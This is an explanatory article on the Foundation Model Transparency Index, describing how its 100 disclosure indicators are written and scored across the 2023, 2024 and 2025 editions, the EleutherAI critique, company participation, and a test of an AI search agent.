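# The Foundation Model Transparency Index: how its 100 indicators are written and scored

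## What the index measures and how an edition is made

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a recurring assessment of how much AI companies tell the public about their main AI model. The researchers who run it check each company's disclosures against 100 specific questions and award one point for each question the disclosures answer well enough, for a total score between 0 and 100. The questions cover topics ranging from the size of the model to the pay of the people who prepare its training data. The researchers have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

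The index is based at Stanford University. Rishi Bommasani, then a doctoral student, and Percy Liang, the director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), assembled the first team from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). CRFM is part of HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. By the third edition, the team also had members from Berkeley, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). A five-member advisory board, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, advises on design and presentation.

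Some of the researchers have ties to companies in the field. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) state that two of them had contributed to BigScience, the open collaboration that built the model on which they scored Hugging Face. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of all three editions, began a role at Google in October 2025. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) state that the team finalized all scores before that date and that Klyman took no part in the project afterwards.

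The team started the index because companies were publishing less about their models and almost nobody had systematically checked which AI companies disclosed what. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the size of the model, the hardware, the amount of computation and the make-up of the training data from its technical report. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with social media, where companies had disclosed little about how they moderated content and shared user data, and the public learned of the consequences late.

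The researchers want the scores to change companies' behaviour as well as describe it. They expect a company to respond when it sees its competitors' scores next to its own, and they hope legislators will borrow the definitions. They also suspect that companies are silent on some topics only because nobody inside has considered whether to disclose them, so a concrete list could help the staff who work on responsible AI. In the first edition, at least one company earned the point on 82 of the 100 indicators, and more than one did on 71. Bommasani and colleagues infer that most of this disclosure is unlikely to seriously damage a business. That seems reasonable for the 71, but the inference is weaker for the 11 where only one company earned the point. For instance, only Hugging Face disclosed its data sources, and its model came from an open research collaboration, which had less to lose from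 disclosure than a company selling access to a model.

### Foundation models and the three domains

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Building one takes huge amounts of data and computation, but adapting one can be as simple as typing instructions. As a result, a few companies build the models that thousands of other companies and a very large public rely on. The index assesses these companies, which the team calls developers, through one flagship model each.

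The questions follow the supply chain of a foundation model. The chain starts with data, computing hardware, energy, human labour and code. Each of these has its own supply chain. Training data, for example, includes articles and videos that other people made and posted. The developer uses these resources to build a model, then offers it through distribution channels such as a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Other firms then build products on it. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 powered a tutor at Khan Academy, a fraud detection tool at Stripe and an internal chatbot at Morgan Stanley.

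The team divides the 100 indicators into three domains that follow a model from development to use. *Upstream* covers what goes into the model, for example whether the developer discloses how much energy the training used. *Model* covers the model itself, including its size, its capabilities and the developer's tests for risks. *Downstream* covers distribution and use, that is, who may use the model, how the developer enforces its rules, and how much and where the model is used. The first two editions had 32 upstream, 33 model and 35 downstream indicators. The team rewrote most of the indicators for the 2025 edition, which has 34 upstream, 30 model and 36 downstream.

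Earlier documentation efforts mostly stopped at the model. Datasheets and model cards, for example, are standard forms for describing a dataset or a model. Bommasani and colleagues added the whole downstream domain because AI affects society most directly through its use. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot easily see what people do with it, so some downstream questions are harder for it to answer. The researchers reply that such a developer can still be fully transparent by stating how much, if at all, it monitors use.

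Developers fill in datasheets and model cards themselves, and many choose not to. The index team assesses every company it selects with the same questions, so the companies can be compared.

### Adding 100 answers into one score

A composite index combines many simpler measurements into a single score for a complex property. The method is common in the social sciences but rare in AI. The best-known example is the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index, which ranks countries using measures of health, education and income. A closer precedent for the Foundation Model Transparency Index is Ranking Digital Rights, an organisation that ranks technology companies on their privacy and freedom of expression policies.

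In the Foundation Model Transparency Index each simple measurement is an indicator: one specific question about disclosure, worth one point. If $x_i$ is 1 when a company earns the point on indicator $i$ and 0 when it does not, the company's score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i$$

The index weights all indicators equally, so a topic with more indicators counts for more in the total. In 2023 the labour behind the training data had seven indicators and outside access to that data had two, so labour counted three and a half times as much. Stating that a model accepts text also added as much to a company's score as stating what it pays its data workers. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who builds an index must simplify when deciding what to include, how to weigh it and how to grade it. They publish the score for every indicator, so readers can recompute the totals with different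 weights.

Some evidence suggests that indexes of this kind influence companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Kogen on the 2018 ranking from Ranking Digital Rights, which covered 26 large technology and telecommunications companies. Kogen read the organisation's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the ranking had clear influence. Interviews cannot separate a ranking's effect from other pressures on those companies, and Bommasani and colleagues call attribution notoriously difficult.

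### What transparency means here

The index gives points for disclosure, so a company can score highly and still behave badly. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this with the wages of data workers, the people who write, label and sort training data. A company that discloses that it pays them one cent an hour earns the wages point, while one that pays $20 an hour without making that public does not. Bommasani said at the launch that a company would likewise get credit for reporting very high energy consumption.

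The argument for scoring this way is that nobody can judge a wage without knowing it. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that the researchers' role is to enable "other actors with greater teeth", meaning regulators and lawmakers, to decide what should change. Few companies disclose wages. In 2023, Anthropic and Hugging Face, whose model involved volunteers providing data, were the only two of the ten companies to earn the wages point. Among the companies in the 2024 edition that disclosed using outside data workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid them. Wages had their own indicator in those two editions, but in 2025 the team made pay part of a broader indicator that also covers where the workers are and what protections they have.

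Transparency in this sense also differs from openness, which in AI usually refers to a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine how it responds. Some developers publish their models' weights, and others keep them private and sell access to the models. Publishing the weights earns one point out of 100 in the 2025 edition, under the indicator "open weights". It does not reveal what data the developer used, what the training cost or who uses the model.

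Open developers tend to score higher, but the link is loose. All three open developers finished in the top four in 2023, and in 2024 the median open developer scored 5.5 points above the median closed one. But in 2025, IBM and AI21 Labs, both open, averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are also open and far better known for it, averaged 30. Writer, which keeps its weights private, finished in the top three that year. The indicators do not seem to favour open developers by design. The team noted in AI Snake Oil's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023) that many indicators are easier for closed developers to satisfy, because they run the service themselves and can see how people use it.

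A third meaning of "transparency", common in AI research, is the ability to explain why a model produced a particular answer. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly exclude it. They assess what a company shares about its practices, so a developer could in principle earn all 100 points for a model whose individual answers nobody can explain. One indicator from 2025 comes close to this third meaning. A developer earns the point if users can see the intermediate text that a model generates on the way to its answer, whether or not that text faithfully describes the model's reasoning.

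### The five steps of an edition

Wan and colleagues break the method into five steps, which also fit the earlier editions.

1. **Write the indicators.** The team drafts 100 questions from the research literature and public debate, consults outside researchers, and sets out what a company must disclose to earn each point.
2. **Select the companies.** The team looks for influential developers of different kinds. Each is then assessed through its flagship model.
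3. **Gather information.** In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. Since 2024 they have asked companies to submit a transparency report that goes through the indicators one by one.
4. **Score.** Researchers compare the information with the standard for each indicator and give a 0 or a 1. In the first two editions two people did this independently for every indicator and then settled their disagreements.
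5. **Engage the companies.** Each developer sees its initial scores and may contest them before publication.

Each company adds 100 scoring decisions. The first edition required 1,000, and the team recorded a score, a source and a written justification for each. For the second edition, the researchers approached companies in December 2023 and January 2024, received reports in February, scored them in March, heard objections in April and published in May, while the third edition took a year.

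The last step changed after 2023. That year, a company could defend itself only with information that was already public on 15 September. From 2024, it could also publish new information during the exchange and earn the point for it. Each edition since then has been an attempt to increase disclosure as well as measure it.

### The editions so far

The results come from Bommasani and colleagues for 2023, from the same lead authors' follow-up for 2024, and from Wan and colleagues for 2025.

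| Edition | Companies scored | Indicator set | Source of evidence | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Public information found by the index team | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports submitted by the companies | 58 | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scored jointly) |
| December 2025 | 13 | New 100 | Reports from 7 companies; reports on the other 6 prepared by the index team | 40.69 | 95 (IBM) |

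The three means are not directly comparable, because the evidence rules changed in 2024, most indicators changed in 2025, and the group of companies changed both times.

The 2024 paper refers to the first two editions as "v1.0" and "v1.1". The 2025 mean is 40.69, which appears as 40 in the abstract of that year's paper and as 41 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The December 2025 edition is the third and latest. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published its paper in 2026, so citations of Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refer to that edition, not a fourth.

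## Writing the 100 indicators

The index team drew the original 100 indicators from existing research and from public debate about AI and earlier digital technologies, and settled the final list with outside researchers. For each indicator, Bommasani and colleagues cite work that argues for more openness on that point. The indicators on energy and carbon, for example, come from research on the environmental impact of training, and those on data workers come from studies of exploitative labour behind AI. For the indicators on usage policies, the team also drew on companies' own guidance and precedents from social media.

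The team drafted new indicators for the 2025 edition between January and March 2025. The advisory board and outside AI researchers reviewed them in March and April, before the team invited any company to take part. The companies still had some influence on the indicators, because the team considered what their staff had said during the earlier editions.

### The parts of an indicator

Each indicator has a short name, a definition phrased as a question, and notes on what a company must disclose to earn the point. In 2025, each indicator also has an example of a sufficient disclosure.

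The notes are necessary because the question alone is often too vague to score. For instance, the 2025 indicator "risk thresholds" is defined as "Are risk thresholds disclosed?", which a company could answer with almost anything. Wan and colleagues explain that these thresholds are the levels at which a company considers a risk too high to accept, high enough to need extra safety checks, or low enough for normal use. Seven of the 13 companies earned this point.

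The indicator "release stages" requires fairly little detail. Google earned the point by stating that it may first test a model internally, then release it to trusted testers, then to a small share of users, with additional testing before it opens a product to people under 18. This statement describes Google's general practice and gives no dates or details for Gemini 2.5, the model being assessed.

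### The original 100 questions

The 2023 set, which the team used again in 2024, has 23 subdomains:

- **Upstream (32):** data (10), data labour (7), compute (7), methods (4), data access (2), data mitigations (2).
- **Model (33):** risks (7), model basics (6), capabilities (5), model mitigations (5), model access (3), limitations (3), trustworthiness (2), inference (2).
- **Downstream (35):** distribution (7), impact (7), usage policy (5), model behaviour policy (3), user data protection (3), model updates (3), feedback (3), user interface (2), downstream documentation (2).

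"Compute" means the hardware and calculation used in training, and "inference" means running the finished model. "Mitigations" are steps to reduce a risk. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first paper, lists every company's score on every indicator. The table shows 12 of the questions and how many of the ten companies earned each point in 2023.

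| Domain | Subdomain | Question | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Data | For all data used in building the model, are the data sources disclosed? | 1 |
| Upstream | Data labour | Are the wages for people who perform data labor disclosed? | 2 |
| Upstream | Compute | Is the amount of energy expended in building the model disclosed? | 1 |
| Upstream | Methods | Are all stages in the model development process disclosed? | 6 |
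| Model | Model access | Is full model access provided to external entities? | 3 |
| Model | Capabilities | Are the model's capabilities demonstrated? | 8 |
| Model | Risks | Are the model's risks evaluated by third parties? | 4 |
| Model | Model mitigations | Are the model mitigations rigorously evaluated, with the results of these evaluations reported? | 4 |
| Downstream | Distribution | Are all distribution channels disclosed? | 10 |
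| Downstream | Usage policy | Is the enforcement protocol for the usage policy disclosed? | 3 |
| Downstream | Feedback | Is a feedback mechanism disclosed? | 9 |
| Downstream | Impact | Is any mechanism to provide redress to users for harm disclosed? | 0 |

Several subdomains contain a series of increasingly demanding indicators on one topic. For example, a company can earn five capabilities points: for describing what its model can do, demonstrating it, evaluating it, letting outsiders reproduce the evaluation, and having third parties evaluate the model too. Nine companies earned the point for description, and three earned the point for third-party evaluation.

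### The 2025 rewrite

The 2025 set has 55 entirely new indicators and only 9 that the team left as they were. The team derived the other 36 from old indicators by changing, splitting or merging them. The new set has 19 subdomains:

- **Upstream (34):** data acquisition (12), compute (9), data properties (5), data processing (3), methods (3), other resources (2).
- **Model (30):** release (8), risks (5), model mitigations (5), model information (4), model access (4), capabilities (4).
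- **Downstream (36):** impact (7), post-deployment monitoring (7), usage data (5), downstream mitigations (5), acceptable use policy (5), model behaviour policy (4), accountability (3).

Some topics also moved between domains. The indicators on model updates, such as whether the company publishes a change log, were in the downstream domain in 2023 and are now in the model domain. So the domain scores are not comparable between the two sets either.

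Wan and colleagues found that companies had sometimes earned points under the old indicators for useless disclosures. In their example, the old capabilities indicator gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", which allowed descriptions as broad as "text generation". The new version requires "a list of capabilities that were *specifically optimized* for during post-training", the stage in which a developer tunes a model after its main training. A list of things the model happens to do well is therefore not enough. Seven of 13 companies earned the new point, compared with nine of ten for the old one.

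Merging indicators also made points harder to earn. In 2023, a company could earn a separate point for disclosing each of its model's input type, output type, components, size and architecture. All ten companies earned the input and output points. In 2025, a company had to disclose all five to earn a single point. Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned no points in the model information subdomain.

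The 2023 indicators covered whether outsiders could reproduce a company's evaluations but set no clear standard for reproducibility. The 2025 indicators require the company to publish the code and the prompts (the inputs it gave the model). Five of ten companies earned the point for reproducible capabilities evaluations in 2023, and two of 13 (AI21 Labs and IBM) did in 2025. Much of that drop probably comes from the new definition, though the companies and models are different too.

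Companies had disclosed nothing on several topics, partly because the questions required complete disclosure. The new set uses "top-5" questions instead, which cover only the five largest items, such as sources of licensed data by volume. The team was lenient about how a company ranks them. These questions are easier, but companies still did not always answer them. For example, only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data.

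A developer that trains its model on rented computers may not know how much energy they used. Since 2025, it can still earn the point for energy use by saying so and naming the company that has the figure. If a contract forbids disclosure, it generally earns the point by saying so clearly. This seems fair to the developer, but it can now earn a point even if the public learns only who has the information. Anyone interested in the energy figures therefore has to read the developer's report as well as its score.

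The team added questions on synthetic data (data that models generate for training), on the protocols that let AI agents work with other software, and on commitments to governments. It also added more questions about the companies themselves, including how they organise their staff, what they plan to release and who reviews a model before deployment.

Wan and colleagues say the "top-5" questions and the credit for missing information came partly from discussions with companies. Both changes make points easier to earn, while the stricter definitions make points harder to earn.

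### How the number of questions sets the weights

Because all indicators have equal weight, a company's total can also be written subdomain by subdomain. If subdomain $k$ has $n_k$ indicators and a company earns a share $p_k$ of them, its total score is

$$S = \sum_k n_k\,p_k$$

In 2025, data acquisition can contribute 12 points, while "other resources", which covers the cost of the model and the organisation of the staff, can contribute only 2. Data acquisition has six times the weight because the team divided it into more indicators, not because they set out to make it six times as important.

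Wan and colleagues also publish an average that weights 15 large subdomains equally, regardless of how many indicators each contains. Google scores higher than Amazon in total, 41 points to 39, but lower in this average, 40% to 42%.

The average leaves out four small subdomains (data processing, methods, other resources and accountability) with 11 indicators between them. They turn out to be important here, as the published scores show:

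| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 indicators | 41 points | 39 points |
| The 89 indicators in the 15 large subdomains | 35 points | 35 points |
| The 11 indicators in the 4 small subdomains | 6 points | 4 points |
| Equal average of the 15 large subdomains | 40% | 42% |
| Equal average of all 19 subdomains | 42% | 40% |

All of Google's lead comes from the four small subdomains. In the other 15, the two companies have the same number of points, but Amazon has the higher average share because it earned more of its points in subdomains with fewer indicators. For example, Google earned two more points than Amazon in data acquisition, which raises its share there by 17 percentage points. Amazon earned one more point than Google in capabilities, which raises its share there by 25 percentage points. But Google has the higher average when all 19 subdomains are included.

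A two-point gap is therefore too small to support a claim that Google is more transparent than Amazon. Larger gaps are more robust. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs are the top three, in that order, both by total points and by average across the 15 large subdomains.

### EleutherAI's critique

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) is the most detailed objection to the original questions. Lambert wrote it with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, and it appeared in the same month as the questions. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, also published it on its blog and later posted a revised version. All four authors had worked on BLOOMZ, the model the index used to score Hugging Face, or belonged to institutions that had.

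The critics mainly argue that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They distinguish a model, which researchers build once, describe in a paper and release under a licence, from a hosted service, which a company runs for customers under terms of service. Many of the questions make sense only for a service, such as whether users can appeal a penalty for breaking the company's rules. The critics count more than ten questions that cannot apply to a model released for research under a permissive licence. For example, Hugging Face cannot know what fraction of the applications built on BLOOMZ belongs to each market sector, and the critics argue that secretly tracking this would betray its users.

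The index gives few points for what machine learning researchers usually mean by transparency. The critics say that a project could prioritize openly releasing its data, models and evaluation procedures and still score as low as 30. They count only three points for access to the weights and the training data. The index team replied that a developer who releases weights can earn six points, including those for a versioning protocol and a change log. EleutherAI answers that GPT-4 earned five of those six even though OpenAI did not release its weights. GPT-4 also earned half the points for methods and model basics, although OpenAI had withheld almost everything about how it built the model. The critics think an index designed for researchers would have given it 0.

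The critics also object to the index's incentives. They call it "mostly pay-to-win" because a large company can hire people to write a document for each indicator without changing what it does, while a small research group cannot. They argue that writing at length about possible harms doesn't make a developer more transparent, just as handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries doesn't make a gun company more transparent. Bommasani and colleagues had listed the danger that companies would treat transparency as a game, and the critics complain that the group built a scorecard anyway.

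Other complaints concern particular questions:

- Developers who rent computers may be unable to find out their energy use or carbon emissions.
- A developer that has received no government inquiries loses a point unless it says so.
- The index asks about tools for detecting a model's output, although the critics say that no reliable detector exists for text.
- Two questions concern evaluations of "trustworthiness", for which there is no agreed standard.
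- Several questions on one topic, such as two kinds of access to the training data, are really levels of a single answer and give that topic extra weight.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index states that it assesses companies. It also suggests that the distributors of an open model could pass usage information back to its developer. The use of AI directly affects society, which is a good reason to ask a company such as Meta or OpenAI how its models are used, but a weaker reason to take points from a research collaboration that sells nothing.

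### The dispute over BLOOMZ

BLOOMZ scored 53 in 2023, one point behind Meta's Llama 2. Lambert and the co-authors rescored it at 87, and the revised version on EleutherAI's blog gives it 85. They dispute these scores in particular:

- **Hardware owner.** The index gave BLOOMZ no point for disclosing who owned the computers. The critics say that the BLOOMZ paper names the owner and that the model's documentation links to the paper. The index accepted information that a developer's documentation explicitly pointed to, so if the critics are right, this zero is a mistake.
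- **Data.** The critics say that the index marked BLOOMZ as not sharing details of its data. In fact it earned six of the ten data points, more than any other model. It missed those on the data's creators, copyright status, licences and personal information.
- **Licence.** BLOOMZ has a RAIL licence, a type of open licence that restricts harmful uses. The critics argue that this covers the questions about permitted users and model behaviour, and that the index wrongly took away at least seven points here.
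- **User data.** The critics say that BLOOMZ lost points on seven of ten questions that assume a developer stores or sells user data. The index team told them that a developer earns such points by stating that it does neither. They consider it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might ask about.
- **Wages and location.** Lambert's original version says that BLOOMZ lost points for not disclosing the pay and location of its data workers. The published scores show that it earned both points, and EleutherAI's revised version drops the passage.

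Bommasani and colleagues offer a partial defence on documentation. The BigScience collaboration made BLOOMZ by training an earlier model, BLOOM, on additional data. BLOOM is unusually well documented, with a study of its environmental impact and information about the creators and licences of its training data. But the index team found no equivalent information about the additional data or the environmental impact of the extra training. They use the term "documentation transience" for the problem of a developer changing a model substantially without updating its documents. The critics reply that the BLOOMZ model card links to details of the additional training, and they think the index should have assessed BLOOM in the first place.

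The defence is relevant to the data and environmental points but does not explain the zero for the hardware owner. It also does not settle the largest disagreement, over whether questions about users and market impact should apply to such a model at all. The journal version of February 2025 keeps BLOOMZ's score of 53 and the zero for the hardware owner, and repeats the original arguments about downstream use and documentation.

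Some of the complaints apply less to the 2025 indicators. Developers who rent computers can now earn the energy point by naming whoever has the figure, and the 2025 version drops the separate trustworthiness subdomain and the questions on government inquiries. Wan and colleagues also state that they exclude non-profit and academic developers because these developers' practices differ from those of for-profit companies. But the question about detecting a model's output remains, open weights are still worth one point, and outside access to the training data is now worth one point instead of two.

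## Choosing companies and models and gathering the evidence

Many more organisations build foundation models than the index can assess. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Britain's competition regulator that listed 160 models from more than 50 organisations. The regulator also found that a few developers controlled most of the market, so the team assessed ten major developers.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index chose ten companies with influential models. The selection was meant to be varied, so it included companies that publish their models' weights and some that do not, makers of text and image models, and both start-ups and technology giants. The companies also had to be established enough to be scored again in later years. Nine of the ten had joined at least one of that year's White House initiatives on AI, so the choice of major developers was not unusual. Seven of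 the ten were based in the United States.

The team left out some East Asian developers it considered important, because they had often published too little for it to attempt an assessment. This probably made the industry look more transparent than it was, since a company could avoid a low score by publishing almost nothing.

In 2024, the team asked 19 companies for reports and scored only the 14 that sent one. Cohere and Inflection, which had been scored in 2023, declined, and 01.AI, Databricks and xAI did not submit reports either. The 2024 mean score of 58 therefore covers only companies that were willing to take part.

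### Who took part in 2025

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and only seven agreed to submit a report. All seven had also submitted one in 2024. The team assessed six more companies that did not submit reports and left out the other ten, nine of which it names.

| Outcome in 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Submitted a report | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Writer |
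| Assessed without submitting a report | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |
| Declined and left out | 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Did not respond and left out | Stability AI, Zhipu AI |

The team picked Anthropic and xAI because their models were among the most advanced, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to cover image models and Mistral to cover Europe. They do not explain why they left out Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, all major companies. Microsoft was scored in 2024 but not in 2025, when it declined to send a report. Mistral sent no report either, but still received 18 points. Readers therefore can't judge a company's transparency from its absence from the 2025 table.

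Wan and colleagues report three of the reasons companies gave for declining, without naming the companies. One company did not consider itself an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses. That is hard to reconcile with the results, because the three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A third said its team was too busy. This is more plausible, because companies had told the researchers in 2024 that they had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before they could release information.

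### One flagship model per company

The index scores each company on a single flagship model because companies usually release many models and do not disclose the same information about each. OpenAI, for example, had built more than a dozen by 2023. If the index averaged scores across all of them, a company could make up for disclosing little about its main product by documenting its minor ones well.

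A company's score can depend heavily on which of its models is assessed. OpenAI published the weights and many details of Whisper, its speech recognition model, but withheld them for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. OpenAI scored 48 in 2023 with GPT-4 as its flagship. With Whisper it would almost certainly have earned more points for the model's size, architecture and access, but readers would have learned little about the model behind OpenAI's main products. GPT-4 was the better choice for an index about influential models, but the score reflects what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4, which can be quite different from what it discloses about other models.

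The team's definition of a flagship has changed. In 2023, it was the model the researchers judged "most salient and/or capable", taking into account how the company described it. In 2024, they let each company name its own flagship and asked it to consider which model had used the most resources, had the most advanced capabilities and had the greatest impact on society. The 2025 edition kept this guidance, and the seven participating companies chose their flagships in consultation with the team. The team presumably chose for the six companies that did not take part.

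The newer definition is more specific, but it also lets a company nominate its best-documented model. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues say they cannot rule out this risk because they do not know enough about a company's operations to verify which model is its most significant.

Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, and it lost all 15 of its upstream points. Between the two assessments, its flagship model changed from Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download, to Mistral Medium 3, whose weights are private. The Index team also rewrote most of the indicators, and it prepared Mistral's report in 2025, whereas the company had written its own in 2024. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each of these three changes contributed to the drop.

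Other companies also changed flagships between the two editions:

| Company | 2024 flagship | 2024 score | 2025 flagship | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral 7B (open) | 55 | Mistral Medium 3 (closed) | 18 |
| IBM | Granite (closed) | 64 | Granite 3.3 (open) | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 (closed) | 75 | Jamba 1.6 (open) | 66 |
| Meta | Llama 2 (open) | 60 | Llama 4 (open) | 31 |

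Mistral's move away from open weights is at most part of the reason its score fell. IBM moved the other way, to an open model, and gained 31 points, but AI21 Labs made the same move as IBM and lost nine. Meta lost 29 points with an open model in both years.

There is also a delay between choosing the models and publishing the scores. For the 2025 edition, companies chose their flagships as of May, and the team published in December. OpenAI's score is for o3, although the company had released GPT-5 by December. The delay was much shorter in 2023, when the team published about a month after the cut-off date for evidence. Most of the extra time in 2025 went into preparing reports, scoring them and discussing the scores with companies.

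### The 2023 search for public information

The cut-off of 15 September 2023 applied to the team's own search too. They counted only what the developer itself had published, and looked for it according to a fixed protocol:

1. For each company, the researchers compiled a list of its main documents. For GPT-4, these included the technical report, the usage policies and the pricing page.
2. They searched these documents for keywords, which they had defined in advance for each indicator.
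3. They also searched the company's website through Google, using the model's name and a keyword, and read the first ten results. For GPT-4's energy use, for example, one search was "gpt-4 energy".
4. They used private browser windows, so that their earlier searches would not affect the results, and linked to archived copies of the pages they relied on.
5. They stopped searching once a single piece of evidence fully settled the score. If they found nothing about a distribution channel, in some cases they tried the channel itself, for example through the company's API.

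The main argument for counting only public information is that anyone can check the scores. The team also wanted to encourage companies to be transparent to the public as a whole. If confidential information earned points, readers would have to trust the researchers, and companies would be rewarded for disclosures the public cannot use.

But this rule excludes information that companies share only with customers or governments. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to give some information to regulators and to the businesses that build on their models. Some companies told the team in 2024 that they were much more transparent with their customers than in public. A business customer may therefore learn more about a model than its score reflects.

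Information was spread across many pages, so the researchers could also miss some of it in their search. The information they found often addressed an indicator only indirectly, which left more room for subjective judgement. The search was also expensive and gave companies no chance to disclose anything new.

### Reports from the companies

In 2024, company reports replaced this search. Companies could include information they had never published, as long as they agreed to its publication.

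This change led companies to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to their scores. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points. Writer disclosed that it had trained its models on 1,024 Nvidia processors for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of energy. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool was not accurate enough.

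Three companies kept the same flagship in 2023 and 2024, and the indicators did not change either. This makes them a useful test of the new rule:

| Company | Flagship in both years | 2023 score | 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 |

AI21 Labs tripled its score without changing its model, while OpenAI gained one point. Asking companies for a report mostly raises the scores of those that still have information to disclose and are willing to disclose it.

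One weakness of relying on reports is that a company gets no point for relevant information it leaves out, even if the information is on its website. In 2023, the researchers several times found evidence for a point in documents that the company itself did not think were sufficient. Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether information is transparent if a systematic search cannot find it. Publishing the reports partly addresses this, since each one collects a company's disclosures in one place, but someone who looks only at the company's website may still not find them.

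### The mixed approach of 2025

For the 2025 edition, the seven participating companies had four weeks to write their reports, with up to two more on request. The team asked them to give the relevant information directly, not just link to existing documents. The new example disclosures also made the answers more uniform, and IBM followed the examples' format almost throughout.

The reports also record what companies refuse to disclose. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did the same for 30. Google sometimes gave reasons, for example that publishing the amount of computation could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. A stated reason is more useful than a blank because readers can judge it.

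For the other six companies, the team went back to the 2023 method and searched websites, code repositories, model documentation, research papers and reports to regulators. A Chinese-speaking member of the team did an extra round of searches on Alibaba and DeepSeek. Even so, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed information hard to find through English searches. They add that the American team may have written some indicators with Western institutions in mind.

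### Testing an AI search agent

The researchers also tested whether an AI agent could do this search. They built one on Anthropic's Claude 4 and gave it the definition, scoring notes and example for each indicator. The agent could make up to ten web searches per indicator, limited to the company's own pages, and could read PDF files. It covered the same six companies as the human search but ran separately. Team members then marked whether the agent or the humans had found more relevant information on each indicator.

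On average, the agent missed information that the humans had found on 8 indicators per company, and found additional information on 13. The results differed a lot between the three domains:

| Domain | Indicators where the agent missed information (mean per company) | Indicators where the agent added information (mean per company) |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream | 2.7 | 8.7 |
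| All | 8 | 13 |

Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream information is usually in a few long documents that require careful reading. Downstream information is more often scattered over many pages, which suits an agent that can run hundreds of searches.

The agent also returned information that looked relevant but was not. People had to remove these false positives, which often required detailed knowledge of the indicator. Wan and colleagues do not say how many there were, so it is hard to tell how much work the agent saved. The team combined the useful findings from both searches and did the scoring itself. This matters particularly for Anthropic, whose model powered the agent.

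The test also shows that the human search was far from complete. For Alibaba, each side found information that the other had missed on 16 indicators. Since the two searches overlapped so poorly, there is probably more information that both missed. The agent's model, Claude 4, dates from the first half of 2025, and newer models are considerably more capable, so anyone planning a similar assessment should repeat the test instead of relying on these numbers.

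### Why company-prepared reports score higher

The seven companies that prepared their own reports in 2025 scored 54 points on average, and the six whose reports the team prepared scored 25. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, account for much of this difference. Without them, the average for company-prepared reports is about 37. Anthropic, whose report the team prepared, scored 46, more than Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Meta.

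Wan and colleagues mainly attribute the gap to new disclosure. A company can put information in its report that no outside search could find, such as how it organises its staff. On 59% of upstream indicators, the only companies to earn points were those that prepared their own reports, compared with 17% of model indicators and 22% of downstream indicators. This pattern fits their explanation, although IBM alone accounts for part of the upstream figure because it earned every upstream point, including the one for training code, which no other company earned.

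The other explanation is that more transparent companies are more likely to take part. To test this, the team looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only through something already public, such as open weights or terms of use, so writing a report should make no difference. Companies that prepared their own reports earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. So the participants seem to have been more transparent to begin with.

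This is a small test, and the whole difference comes from four of the six indicators, because all 13 companies earned the points for terms of use and for a change log. A gap of 1.1 points out of six corresponds to about 18 points out of 100, while the actual gap was 29. That would leave about 11 points to be explained by the reports themselves, not far from the 14.2 points that new information added in 2024. The six indicators may not be typical of the rest, so these figures are approximate, but both explanations probably matter.

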